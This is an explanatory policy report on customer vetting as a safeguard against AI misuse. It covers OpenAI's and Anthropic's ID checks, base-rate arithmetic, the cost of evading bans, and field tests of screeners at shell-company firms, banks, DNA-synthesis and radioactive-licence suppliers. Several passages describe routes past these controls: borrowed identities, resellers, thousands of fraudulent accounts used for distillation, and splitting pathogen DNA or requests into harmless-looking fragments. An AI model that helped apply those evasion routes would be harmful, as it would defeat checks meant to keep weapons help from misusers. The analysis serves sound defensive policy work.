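# Customer vetting as a safety control for AI: what it can and cannot stop

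## Customer vetting and the kinds of misuse it is meant to prevent

Customer vetting means checking who a customer is, who controls it and what it says it will do, before or during its access to a product. Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC, and do it because criminals and terrorists use companies and accounts to disguise where their money comes from. Companies that sell access to powerful AI models have begun vetting customers too, because they worry that a customer will misuse a model, for example to attack computer networks or to get help with a biological weapon.

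Customer vetting came to AI through a focus on the firms that supply its processing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government should make these firms run KYC schemes. The proposal aimed at early warning of sudden advances and at tighter export controls, so it mostly concerned people who build models. Vetting has since spread to people who only use them. In April 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed a check that would give customers who passed access to its most advanced models. Rimjhim Singh reported in the Business Standard at the time that the company's reason was to reduce unsafe use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began asking some users for photo ID in April 2026.

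### The parts of a check

US banking rules divide customer vetting into four duties. *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, lists them for banks, brokers and similar firms. These firms must establish who the customer is, find out who owns or controls a corporate customer, understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, and keep monitoring it, which includes reporting suspicious transactions and updating customer records.

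Identity verification matches a person to an official document, often with a live selfie. A successful match shows that the person is the one on the document, but not what they intend to do. When the customer is a company, it shows only that someone with an official document filled in the form.

Ownership checks are meant to fill that gap by identifying the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever name is on the papers. Under the FinCEN rule, a bank must identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of a corporate customer, plus one individual who controls it. If five partners each own 20 percent, the bank has to identify only the person who controls the firm. Ownership checks are most needed for front companies, which deal on behalf of a hidden party, and shell companies, which have no real business of their own.

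Screening compares a customer's name with official lists of people and firms flagged by an authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling access to large-scale computing, proposes checking every verified identity against global watchlists. Screening is only as reliable as the identity check before it, since a customer using someone else's name will pass if that name isn't listed. It also misses anyone whom no authority has yet noticed.

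A seller can also ask what the customer wants the product for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a version of this check for advanced chips and computing. The customer declares its line of business, intended workloads and the regions where it will run them, and acknowledges the prohibited uses. The seller then compares the declaration with business registry filings and, where they exist, annual reports and financial statements. According to the paper, this would probably fail against sophisticated actors, who could set up or buy a front company whose stated business justifies heavy computing. This is a judgement about the design, not a trial result, but the reasoning is hard to fault because the seller is comparing one set of the customer's statements with another.

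These checks describe the customer only on the day they are done. Companies change hands, staff leave, and an honest customer can share a password. Banks must therefore refresh their records "on a risk basis", which in practice means more attention to riskier customers. Even in banking, how often to check is still unsettled. In 2026, for example, FinCEN granted relief from the requirement to identify and verify beneficial owners at each account opening.

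### Usage monitoring

Usage monitoring means examining customers' requests and account activity to find misuse. Banking rules group it with vetting. With AI models, it helps to separate monitoring from vetting, which examines who the customer is, because either can fail while the other works.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, separates vetting from other safeguards. It sets out three claims OpenAI may rely on to guard against malicious users, such as professional hackers and terrorists. The first is that the model refuses harmful tasks and resists attempts to trick it. The second is that monitors will stop or catch misusers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The third, "trust-based access", is that the people given access will not use the model for severe harm. At least one of these claims must apply to each plausible known route to severe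 harm, so on paper vetting alone could cover a route. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, confirmed that the company would keep using the policy.

Monitoring uses auxiliary AI models to scan requests, answers and overall patterns of use for harmful tasks. The system blocks some requests automatically and passes others to human reviewers. Staff investigate, ban accounts and in some cases go to the police. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. Anthropic enforces its terms of service and its rules on supported regions as well as its usage policy, so the total does not show how many of those users were dangerous.

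Vetting and monitoring each make up for a weakness in the other. Banning an account does little to stop someone who can open another in two minutes, so OpenAI's framework uses KYC both to make users traceable and to prevent banned actors from creating new accounts at scale. Vetting, unless it is repeated, checks customers only before they get access. OpenAI proposes to test trust-based access by releasing a model to wider groups of users in steps and watching carefully for abuse, so the evidence that vetting has picked the right people would come from monitoring them.

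### What vetting could achieve

Vetting has at least four possible purposes. If a company passes a check by lying, whether the check was worthless depends on what it was for.

Keeping bad actors out is the most ambitious of these aims. Measuring success requires a catch rate, the share of would-be misusers that the provider refused. A provider cannot calculate this from its own files, because nobody knows what the people it refused would have done, and the misusers it admitted look, at that point, like everyone else. Researchers can get a better estimate by sending in testers who pose as bad customers. But even a high catch rate would not show whether refused customers got the same help elsewhere.

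Vetting can also make access more expensive without permanently excluding anyone. A misuser who has to find a willing stranger with a valid passport spends money and time, and may have to do so again after every ban. Evaluating this effect requires estimating how much a misuser must spend and how much the misuse is worth to them. OpenAI's framework includes a measure of this kind in its tests of monitoring. Testers try to create a certain number of accounts without detection, and the company assesses their success relative to the resources they spent.

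A third purpose is to make misuse traceable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further and argues that verified identities, declared purposes and auditable records deter misuse. Traceability is fairly easy to assess by looking for cases in which the record led investigators to the right person, and for the share of records that carried someone else's name. Deterrence also requires that would-be misusers know about the record, expect somebody to follow it up, and care about the consequences. A salaried laboratory worker probably meets all those conditions. A hacker in a country that will not extradite meets fewer, and a terrorist who expects to die may meet none.

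Finally, vetting can let a provider give approved customers capabilities that it withholds from the public. OpenAI does this for security specialists through Trusted Access for Cyber, a trusted-access programme described in its *Cybersecurity Action Plan*. Such a programme should be judged by what vetted customers do with the extra capability, good and bad, compared with what they would have done on the ordinary service, rather than by how many misusers it blocks. It could be worth having even if it occasionally admits a misuser.

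### Checks at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

Neither company checks everyone's documents. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, a new ChatGPT account does not need a phone number. A developer needs one to create a first key for the API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model, but not to create later keys. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company may still occasionally ask any user for a government ID to confirm eligibility, and it makes no exceptions for those it asks.

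Organisations face the heavier check. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may require business verification, identity verification or both before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes. Advertisers need only business verification. An organisation gives its legal name as it appears in official records, its address and its contact details, and describes its activities or its intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents, and evidence that the person filling in the form is authorised to do so. It may then consult registration or tax records, examine the documents and carry out "compliance or risk screening".

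To verify a person's identity, OpenAI requires an original, physical ID and, on request, a selfie. It does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital licences. One person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access after repeated attempts. The first version, in April 2025, was less strict. It let an ID verify one organisation every 90 days, so one willing person could have verified as many as five in a year.

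Organisations that fail OpenAI's check keep the access they already have. The check therefore restricts only what the company has chosen to put behind it, such as a new model or a particular feature.

Anthropic's check is more selective. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and a phone, because Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also needs its legal name, address and registration number. In April, when the checks began, they covered only individuals, and Anthropic accepted a selfie from a computer's webcam.

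An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for instance to decide an appeal, but does not keep copies. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, covers an image of the document, the information on it, such as the ID number and date of birth, and an image of the user. The data may also include a template of the user's facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The policy changes took effect on 8 July 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, apply only to consumer accounts. Business plans and the developer platform come under separate commercial terms.

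Anthropic has described the trigger for its ID checks in more than one way. In April a spokesperson said the checks applied to a small number of cases with signs of "potentially fraudulent or abusive behaviour", according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). In June another spokesperson, Michael Aciman, told reporters that they applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal. The help page's wording is broader than either statement. The checks were still selective at the end of October, when Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported complaints from Russian passport holders about bans.

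According to the spokespeople, Anthropic monitors use first and vets customers second. Most users therefore don't have to show a passport, but someone whose misuse goes undetected may never have to show one either.

Set beside the banking rule, both companies' checks on organisations look thin in the same place:

| Part of vetting | FinCEN's rule for banks | OpenAI's check | Anthropic's check |
|---|---|---|---|
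| Identity | Customer's identity | Physical ID for some products, selfie on request | Physical ID, possible selfie |
| Ownership | Anyone with 25 percent or more, plus one controller | No question about owners | No question about owners |
| Official lists | Not among the four duties | Compliance or risk screening | No mention |
| Declared purpose | Nature and purpose of the relationship | Activities or intended use | No question about purpose |
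| Repeat checks | Updates on a risk basis | No schedule | No schedule |

The table covers what the companies ask of an organisation on their help pages. Anthropic also has rules on customers' regions and ownership, which it enforces by other means.

Other developers have made looser promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that would run KYC screening on "users with high output needs". The reviewers gave that developer 0 percent for proof that its containment measures, including access controls, would be sufficient. Screening by output volume could also miss some of the most dangerous customers, because they would not need much output.

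### Six kinds of misuser

Vetting probably works better against some misusers than others, as OpenAI's two examples of malicious users show. The hacker who automates attacks needs heavy use over a long period, while the terrorist with a faulty weapon design may need only a handful of good answers. A check that hampers one could have no effect on the other, and companies and employees who misuse AI differ in still more ways. Most misusers fall into one of six categories.

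- The casual opportunist acts out of curiosity or for a small gain, usually from a personal account and without much planning. Such a person is unlikely to pay for a false identity, so even a modest check may be enough to put them off.
- The organised criminal treats accounts as a business expense, expects to lose some of them to bans, and can buy or borrow identities to replace them. Vetting affects this group mainly through the price. One source of supply is the reseller, an unauthorised business that passes other people's requests to a model through accounts it holds.
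- The state-linked company has a real registration number, real staff and perhaps real products, and serves a government or military interest on the side. It may want large volumes of output for distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Registry checks tend to confirm its story because the registry entries are true. Questions about ownership and end use come closer to the problem, and a front company can answer those as well.
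- The lone actor who needs one account has a genuine passport, no criminal record and a small number of questions. Watchlists contain nothing on such a person, and neither a volume trigger nor a limit of one account per person gets in the way. What remains is the fear of leaving a trace, for anyone who feels it.
- The vetted insider works for an organisation that has passed every check, or has personally passed them, and misuses the access that follows. More vetting at the entrance does little about this. The employer's supervision and the provider's monitoring have to do the work.
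- The person who uses a downloadable model runs it on a private or rented machine and so meets no check by the model's developer. There is no account to verify or ban, and the developer cannot see the requests. Keeping such a person off a hosted service helps only to the extent that the hosted model can do something harmful that the downloaded one cannot.

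## What the arithmetic says about screening customers

Vetting is meant to find the few dangerous customers among many harmless ones. How well it can work depends heavily on the base rate, the share of customers who intend misuse. Suppose a provider has 10 million customers, of whom 100 intend serious harm. Its check catches 90 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and they overstate how well the check would work, since a passport scan does not measure intent.

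### One flag in 1,100

The check flags 90 of the 100 misusers. It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,999,900 customers, which makes about 100,000 false positives. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged customer is a misuser. It divides the share of customers who are misusers and get a flag by the share of all customers who get one:

(0.9 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0009

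Suppose one customer in 100,000 is a misuser, and a check flags 90 percent of misusers but also 1 percent of honest customers. A flagged customer then has about a one in 1,100 chance of being a misuser, roughly 90 times the chance before the check. For half the flags to be correct, the check would have to wrongly flag only about one honest customer in 110,000 while still catching 90 percent of misusers.

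US security agencies have the same problem when they screen staff with lie detectors. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee worked out what would happen if 10 employees in 10,000 were spies and the test was better than any polygraph in real use. Set to catch 80 percent of the spies, the test would wrongly accuse about 200 people for each spy it found. The committee varied the test's accuracy, the threshold for failing and the base rate (the share of spies among those tested), and found that the base rate mattered most by far. With one spy in 1,000 people, there were about 1,000 times as many false accusations per spy found as with one in two.

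Usage monitoring can also produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers software for detecting when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. One detector ranked attacks above other runs about 88 percent of the time, yet if one run in 1,000 were an attack, only 0.4 percent of its alerts would be real. It also flagged 39 percent of the harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks, compared with 12 percent of ordinary harmless runs. An AI provider can expect a similar pattern, with more false positives among security researchers and virologists, whose work resembles misuse. Unlike a check at sign-up, monitoring gathers more evidence with every request, which helps most against customers who make many requests.

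A provider can reduce false positives by collecting more warning signs and flagging only customers who show many of them, but most of the customers it flags would still be honest. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, analysed a system that tracks 1,000 signs, each of which an innocent person shows by chance 0.5 percent of the time, and flags anyone with at least 15. Innocent people show five signs on average, and about 226 in every million reach 15. Among 10 million customers, that makes about 2,260 false positives, far fewer than 100,000 but still more than 20 for each of the 100 misusers, even if the system caught them all. The improvement is also fragile, because by the same formula a provider that doubled the number of signs to 2,000 and left the threshold at 15 would flag about 8 percent of its honest customers.

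The base rate also depends on the kind of misuse. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, which shows that some violations are common. When a violation is common, a screen of the same accuracy flags far fewer innocent customers for each violator it catches. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in that period and reversed 1,700 bans, or about one in 850 of the total (Anthropic, 2026). This is a minimum, because some people who are wrongly banned never appeal.

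Whether 100,000 false positives are tolerable depends on what a flag leads to. If the provider bans everyone it flags, it loses 100,000 honest customers to stop 90 people. If it asks them for a passport, most lose a few minutes. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for nine people. A large company could afford that to stop 90 people who intend serious harm, as long as the reviewers could tell them from the honest customers.

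### Where a second check adds something

Suppose the reviewers' check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent. It would flag 81 of the 90 misusers flagged so far and about 1,000 of the 100,000 honest customers, so one in 13 of the customers it flags would be a misuser. A third such check would leave 73 misusers and only 10 honest customers flagged. But the number of misusers missed would rise from 10 after one check to 19 after two and 27 after three.

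The National Research Council calls this serial testing, in which only people who fail one test go on to the next. In parallel testing, anyone who fails even one test is flagged, so the same two checks would catch 99 of the 100 misusers but wrongly flag about 199,000 honest customers. A provider therefore has to decide whether it is worse to miss misusers or to flag honest customers.

These figures no longer hold if both checks make mistakes about the same people. Someone with a newly issued passport and no fixed address may look suspicious to an automated check and to a human reviewer for the same reason. If the second check flags exactly the customers the first one did, the provider has paid for both checks and still has 90 misusers among 100,000 honest people. Even a small overlap makes the second check much less useful. Suppose that 5 percent of the wrongly flagged customers have some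 feature that always triggers the second check too, while the rest have the usual 1 percent chance of being flagged again. About 5,950 honest customers then remain instead of 1,000, and one flag in 74 is real instead of one in 13.

Misses that several checks share are worse, because misusers look for them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme case while discussing methods for making AI systems safe. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, they all fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, the other nine add nothing to the first, and the chance of failure stays at 10 percent. A borrowed identity has much the same effect on vetting. When the real owner of a passport agrees to help a misuser, all three of the provider's checks pass, because the document is genuine, the selfie matches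 and the name is on no watchlist.

Vetting and monitoring are more likely to fail independently, because vetting examines the person and monitoring examines the requests. A provider can lose this advantage by monitoring verified customers less closely. The National Research Council committee found a widespread belief in federal agencies that anyone who passed a polygraph was "cleared" of suspicion, and warned against relaxing other precautions on that basis. In the example above, the 10 misusers who pass the first check would benefit from lighter monitoring.

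A provider can also make its flags more accurate by checking only a group with a higher share of misusers. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million customers use some dangerous capability, including 50 of the 100 misusers. A single run of the original check on that group flags 45 misusers and about 1,000 honest customers, so about one flag in 23 is correct. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) shows the same effect with a detector that catches 95 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. About 16 percent of its flags are correct when one essay in 100 is AI-written, and 95 percent when half are. This is a good reason to require ID checks for a particular feature or after a warning from monitoring, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The weakness is that the check misses the 50 misusers outside the group.

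### The price of evasion per unit of use

Making misuse more expensive, another of vetting's purposes, calls for a different calculation.

Suppose a misuser wants N exchanges with a model, each consisting of a request and its answer. If each account provides k exchanges before the provider bans it, and a replacement costs c, the misuser needs N/k accounts, which cost c × N/k in total. Evasion therefore adds c/k per exchange to whatever the provider charges for use. Vetting raises c because each new account needs another identity, and monitoring lowers k because the provider bans accounts sooner.

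According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, or about 667 per account. If each account had cost $30, the total would have been $720,000, or about 4.5 cents per exchange. The $30 is only a rough stand-in for the cost of hiring a real person to pass a check, not a price for AI accounts. Qian (2026) reports that black-market iris scans, taken from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, sold for less than that.

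The same calculation with other values gives these costs per exchange:

| Price of a replacement account (c) | Ban after 67 exchanges | Ban after 667 exchanges | Ban after 6,667 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 4.5 cents | 0.45 cents | 0.045 cents |
| $30 | 45 cents | 4.5 cents | 0.45 cents |
| $300 | $4.50 | 45 cents | 4.5 cents |

A provider can raise the misuser's cost from 4.5 cents per exchange to 45 cents by making accounts ten times as expensive or by banning them ten times as fast. Doing both raises it to $4.50, and the cost of 16 million exchanges goes from $720,000 to $72 million. Each measure multiplies the other's effect, so neither does much if the other is missing. If monitoring never leads to a ban, the misuser can spread the price of one identity over unlimited use, and if new accounts are free, fast bans cost the misuser almost nothing.

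The cost of an account depends as much on the rules for reusing an identity as on the identity's price. OpenAI's original limit, which allowed one helper up to five verifications a year, would have cut the cost of a $30 identity to $6 per organisation. Under the current limit of one, each organisation costs the full $30. Vetting records can also help a provider shut down accounts sooner, if it uses the payment card or registration details from one account it has caught to find others.

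Prices for text-message verifications, which people buy to open fake accounts, suggest that identity rules do raise c. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025 the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where the researchers attribute the high price to the cost of SIM cards and photo ID rules. They think more expensive SIM cards probably reduce abuse, though they measured prices, not abuse. They also bought verifications for fake US Facebook accounts, which worked 21 percent of the time with one large supplier and over 90 percent with another. At a 21 percent success rate, each working verification costs almost five times the listed price, so checks that defeat most attempts raise c even when the advertised price stays low.

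The formula leaves out what the misuse is worth. A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message cannot pay 4.5 cents for each one, but a company building a competing model might regard $720,000 as a modest research expense. The formula also assumes that replacements are always available at the same price. Heavy demand may push the price up, but perhaps not very far. The Cambridge team found that in the run-up to national elections, the price of verifications rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp.

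### The customer who needs only one account

The cost per exchange doesn't matter to someone with only a handful of dangerous questions. Nobody can buy a fraction of an account, so a person who wants 20 answers pays c once, as long as the provider doesn't ban the account before the twentieth answer. Cutting k from 6,667 to 67 makes no difference to that person. Raising c from $30 to $300 would probably not stop someone planning a mass killing, and it wouldn't affect a person who signs up with their own passport and pays nothing extra.

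Monitoring can still stop such a person, but only if it detects the danger within those 20 exchanges. Vetting can help either by keeping the customer out or by making them afraid to ask.

The low base rate is an even bigger problem for refusing customers. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, estimates that about three people per 100 million become jihadist terrorists in Western countries each year. If a provider's customers were like the general population, about one new jihadist terrorist would appear among 10 million of them every three years. Sageman argues that indicators meant to find these people mostly pick out vocal sympathisers who never turn to violence. AI customers may not resemble the general population, and jihadists are not the only people who might want a weapon. Even so, Sageman's estimate suggests that a figure of 100 serious misusers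 in 10 million may be too high for this threat, in which case fewer than one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

### When fear of being traced works

Screening could still prevent misuse by making people afraid of being caught. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* claims that verified identities deter misuse, and research on crime gives this some support. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research arm of the US Department of Justice, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of punishment.

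The best evidence on what a record alone can do comes from Denmark. In 2005 the country expanded its police DNA database, and the share of people charged with crimes who were registered rose from 4 percent to almost 40 percent within months. In *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, Anker, Doleac and Landersø compared people charged shortly before the change with people charged shortly after it. Registration cut reoffending within a year by up to 42 percent. Registration also helps the police solve crimes, so to isolate deterrence the researchers looked at charges filed too soon after the offence for a DNA match to have played a part. They estimate that a 1 percent increase in the chance of detection reduces crime by more than 2 percent. The effect was larger for first-time offenders and for people with children, who perhaps had more to lose.

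A customer record at an AI company is a weaker deterrent than a DNA profile. The Danish offenders had already been through a police station and knew that their profile was on file. A misuser can also open an account with a stranger's passport, whereas a burglar can't swap their DNA for someone else's.

A South Korean law from July 2007 came closer to online vetting. It required large websites to verify people's identities before they could post, though users could still write under nicknames. Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* studied two political discussion forums before and after the law, and found that swearing and slander fell among frequent posters but did not change substantially among occasional ones. Most large Korean sites already verified identities at sign-up, so the law may have worked partly by reminding people that they could be found.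 The country's Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012 and found that it had done little to curb the anonymous libel it was meant to stop, according to JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012). The forum study concerns insults rather than weapons, but its occasional posters most resemble a customer with 20 questions.

A record deters a misuser only if they expect four things to happen: somebody notices the harm, investigators connect it to the provider's records, the records contain the misuser's real name, and the authorities act. The overall risk is the product of the chances at each step. If each chance is 50 percent, the misuser faces a risk of about 6 percent, and if any one is zero, so is the total. Better identity verification improves only the third step. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, adds that deterrence depends on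 how likely people think they are to be caught, and that it is a costly way to get small gains in compliance. A provider can still benefit if misusers overestimate the risk. The National Research Council committee thought that polygraph screening might deter spies even if it caught few of them, particularly if staff were unsure how strict it was, but the committee found little scientific evidence on this.

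The chain fails at the third step if the customer borrows an identity, because the record leads to the person who lent the passport. It fails there with resellers too because, as Qian points out, the provider sees only the reseller's server. For a misuser who knows where to find these services, the deterrent is therefore roughly the price of getting around vetting, perhaps tens of dollars, plus the risk of dealing with criminals. Vetting should work better on amateurs, who don't know where to look, and on people who use their own names and have a career or a family to protect.

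If an attacker expects to die or wants credit for the attack, a customer record is useful only if someone acts on it beforehand, which requires a warning from monitoring or a tip from outside. The police can then use the record to find out whom to visit. Jonas and Harper drew a similar lesson from the attacks of 11 September 2001 in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*. They opposed searching data for unknown terrorists and argued that agencies needed to be able to find and combine information about specific suspects quickly.

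## Experiments that tested whether screeners can be fooled

The calculations above used invented accuracy figures. Better figures come from researchers and auditors who posed as customers, or submitted forged documents, and recorded who let them through. They tested banks, makers of synthetic DNA, licensing officials, identity-checking software and firms that set up companies. None of these tests involved an AI provider, so each result applies to AI companies only to the extent that the screener's position resembles theirs.

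### Company formation firms and banks

The largest of these experiments concerned shell companies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, expects firms that form companies for clients to identify the real owner. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe testing whether firms do this. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they emailed nearly 3,800 firms in 181 countries to request a confidential company and ask what identity documents they would need to send. They randomly varied how risky the sender appeared, so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the apparent risk. They sent a follow-up question to firms that gave no clear answer about documents.

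The team counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a photo ID, and as partly compliant if it asked for an uncertified one. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report the results of that round and of a second one a decade later:

| Outcome of each approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
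| Asked for certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for uncertified photo ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the first round, 22 percent of all replies, and 30 percent of replies from firms willing to do business, offered a company without requiring any ID. A customer seeking an untraceable company would have needed about 11 emails to find a seller in the first round and about 10 in the second. The researchers put little weight on the decline because they found many of the firms through web searches and the two pools differed. They do conclude that ten years of stricter rules on ownership brought no visible improvement.

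Screening was weaker in rich countries than in offshore centres, despite the centres' reputation for secrecy. A customer needed more than 25 approaches to find an untraceable company in an offshore centre, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. In the United States, 78 percent of emails went unanswered, but of the 660 replies, 274 offered a company without ID and only 62 asked for ID. The researchers think offshore centres probably improved because the FATF, and the United States in particular, had put pressure on them.

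Sharman (2014), in a post also called *Global Shell Games*, reports almost no correspondence between how firms in a country behaved and the country's FATF rating. The 2022 paper compared firms' behaviour with a separate database of national laws and found a modest link, with the laws accounting for about 17 percent of the variation between countries. An AI company's published vetting policy may also be weak evidence of what its checks do in practice.

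The firms also paid little attention to who was asking. The low-risk sender came from a small, rich country with little corruption. A second sender came from a corruption-prone country and worked in government procurement. He got fewer replies than the low-risk sender, but the firms that did reply were less likely to ask for proper documents. The researchers suspect that careful firms ignored him while careless ones replied. A third sender came from a country associated with terrorism and said he worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. He got fewer replies, fewer offers to do business without ID, and fewer requests for ID. Firms tended to ignore alarming customers rather than check them.

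*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that an offer to pay extra made firms less compliant and that mentioning international law had no significant effect. Emails that falsely claimed the US tax authority enforced the ownership rules led to fewer offers of anonymous companies.

A real criminal would not volunteer such obvious warning signs, so a screener that ignores them is unlikely to notice subtler ones. The same applies to any AI provider that asks customers to describe their activities and then does little with the answer. The finding that many firms never asked for ID applies less well to AI companies, because their software requests it and will not skip the request when a customer offers to pay extra. A customer refused by an AI company also has fewer alternatives, since only a few companies offer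 the strongest models, while thousands of firms offer company formation.

The experiment tested only whether firms asked for identification, which is easier than checking whether it is the customer's own. A firm that asked for a passport copy counted as a success even though a criminal could have sent somebody else's. The book opens with a similar case. In 2009 Thai forces seized 35 tons of North Korean weapons on a cargo plane, and investigators traced the company that had hired the plane to its sole director, Lu Zhang. She was a cook at a Burger King in Auckland who knew nothing about the weapons. A company formation business had paid her $15 for each document she signed.

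The same team later tested banks, which have stricter duties and more staff to carry them out. They formed 12 shell companies and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to open accounts for them, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Requests that showed signs of terrorist financing got more refusals and more non-replies. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks otherwise "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all. The customer's claimed revenue, whether $500,000 or $30 million, made just as little difference. The researchers think these results may fit organisations that follow routines better than organisations that weigh risk against reward.

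About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so papers from any representative would have been enough. OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks on organisations have the same gap.

### Gene-synthesis companies

Gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, have two ways of keeping dangerous material from the wrong people. Sequence screening compares the ordered DNA with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, much as an AI provider's monitoring examines requests. Customer screening checks who the buyer is and whether they have a plausible use for the order.

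Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, describe a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with FBI approval. The researchers divided the sequences for the toxin ricin and for the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, into pieces and ordered between two and eight pieces from each of 38 companies. Kevin Esvelt, who led the work, told the US Senate that 36 of the companies shipped their orders. Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, said the deliveries contained enough DNA to make the infectious virus three times over.

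Sequence screening failed partly because of the law. US rules restrict DNA that can produce the virus as it is, but not pieces that someone would first have to join together. Edison and colleagues argue that this makes screening ineffective however accurate it is, because a company can recognise a fragment and still have no legal duty to withhold it. Companies also could not see what the others were supplying. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* traces the gap in the rules to at least 2006, when a federal advisory board examined them and only the genomes most readily turned into a virus were restricted.

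The buyer needed no loophole to get past customer screening. They used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research and falsely claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. A search for the organisation's name might have been enough to raise doubts. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), the orders went to an office address without laboratory space, and only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Membership of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's trade group, made almost no difference. Twelve of its 13 members in the test shipped the orders, as did 24 of the 25 other companies.

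It is hard to say how much each failure contributed. Every order came from the same sort of implausible buyer, so without a comparison group of respectable buyers, the test cannot show whether the buyer's story affected anyone's decision. A company that saw nothing dangerous in the order also had little reason to look hard at the buyer, so missing the danger may have caused both checks to fail.

Esvelt told the Senate that the trade group wants Congress to regulate its members. The members do not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. The rules still did not cover fragments in January 2026, when Edison and colleagues published their results. They want the government to regulate fragments as it regulates the complete pathogens. The Institute for Progress' *How to secure the DNA supply chain* describes a similar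 experience on a smaller scale, in which the institute's staff had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office and were asked no questions.

AI providers also have trouble judging whether a customer is legitimate, since there is no official register of people entitled to ask dangerous questions about viruses. They have one advantage over DNA companies, which is that they can cut off an account after the first suspicious request, whereas a DNA company cannot take back a parcel. This advantage shrinks if a customer splits a project across several accounts or providers, since each account then contains only a harmless-looking part.

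### Licences for radioactive material

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has tried three times to obtain radioactive material under false pretences. US buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state to which the NRC has delegated licensing. The screeners are public officials with legal powers, a duty to ask questions and relatively few applicants.

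In 2007, Government Accountability Office investigators obtained a genuine licence for a business that existed only on paper. They then approached two suppliers of industrial gauges that contain radioactive material. One offered twice as many as they had asked for, with a volume discount, according to Fox News' *Sting operation nets government license to handle radioactive materials*. That supplier did not check the terms of the licence with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The investigators also applied to the state of Maryland, but withdrew the application after officials said they wanted to visit the company.

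Maryland stopped the application by announcing a site visit, without having to detect the fraud. The applicant had already satisfied a federal agency on paper, but the business had no premises to inspect. This was only one application in one state, and the investigators had not prepared for a visit. Someone with more money could have rented a building.

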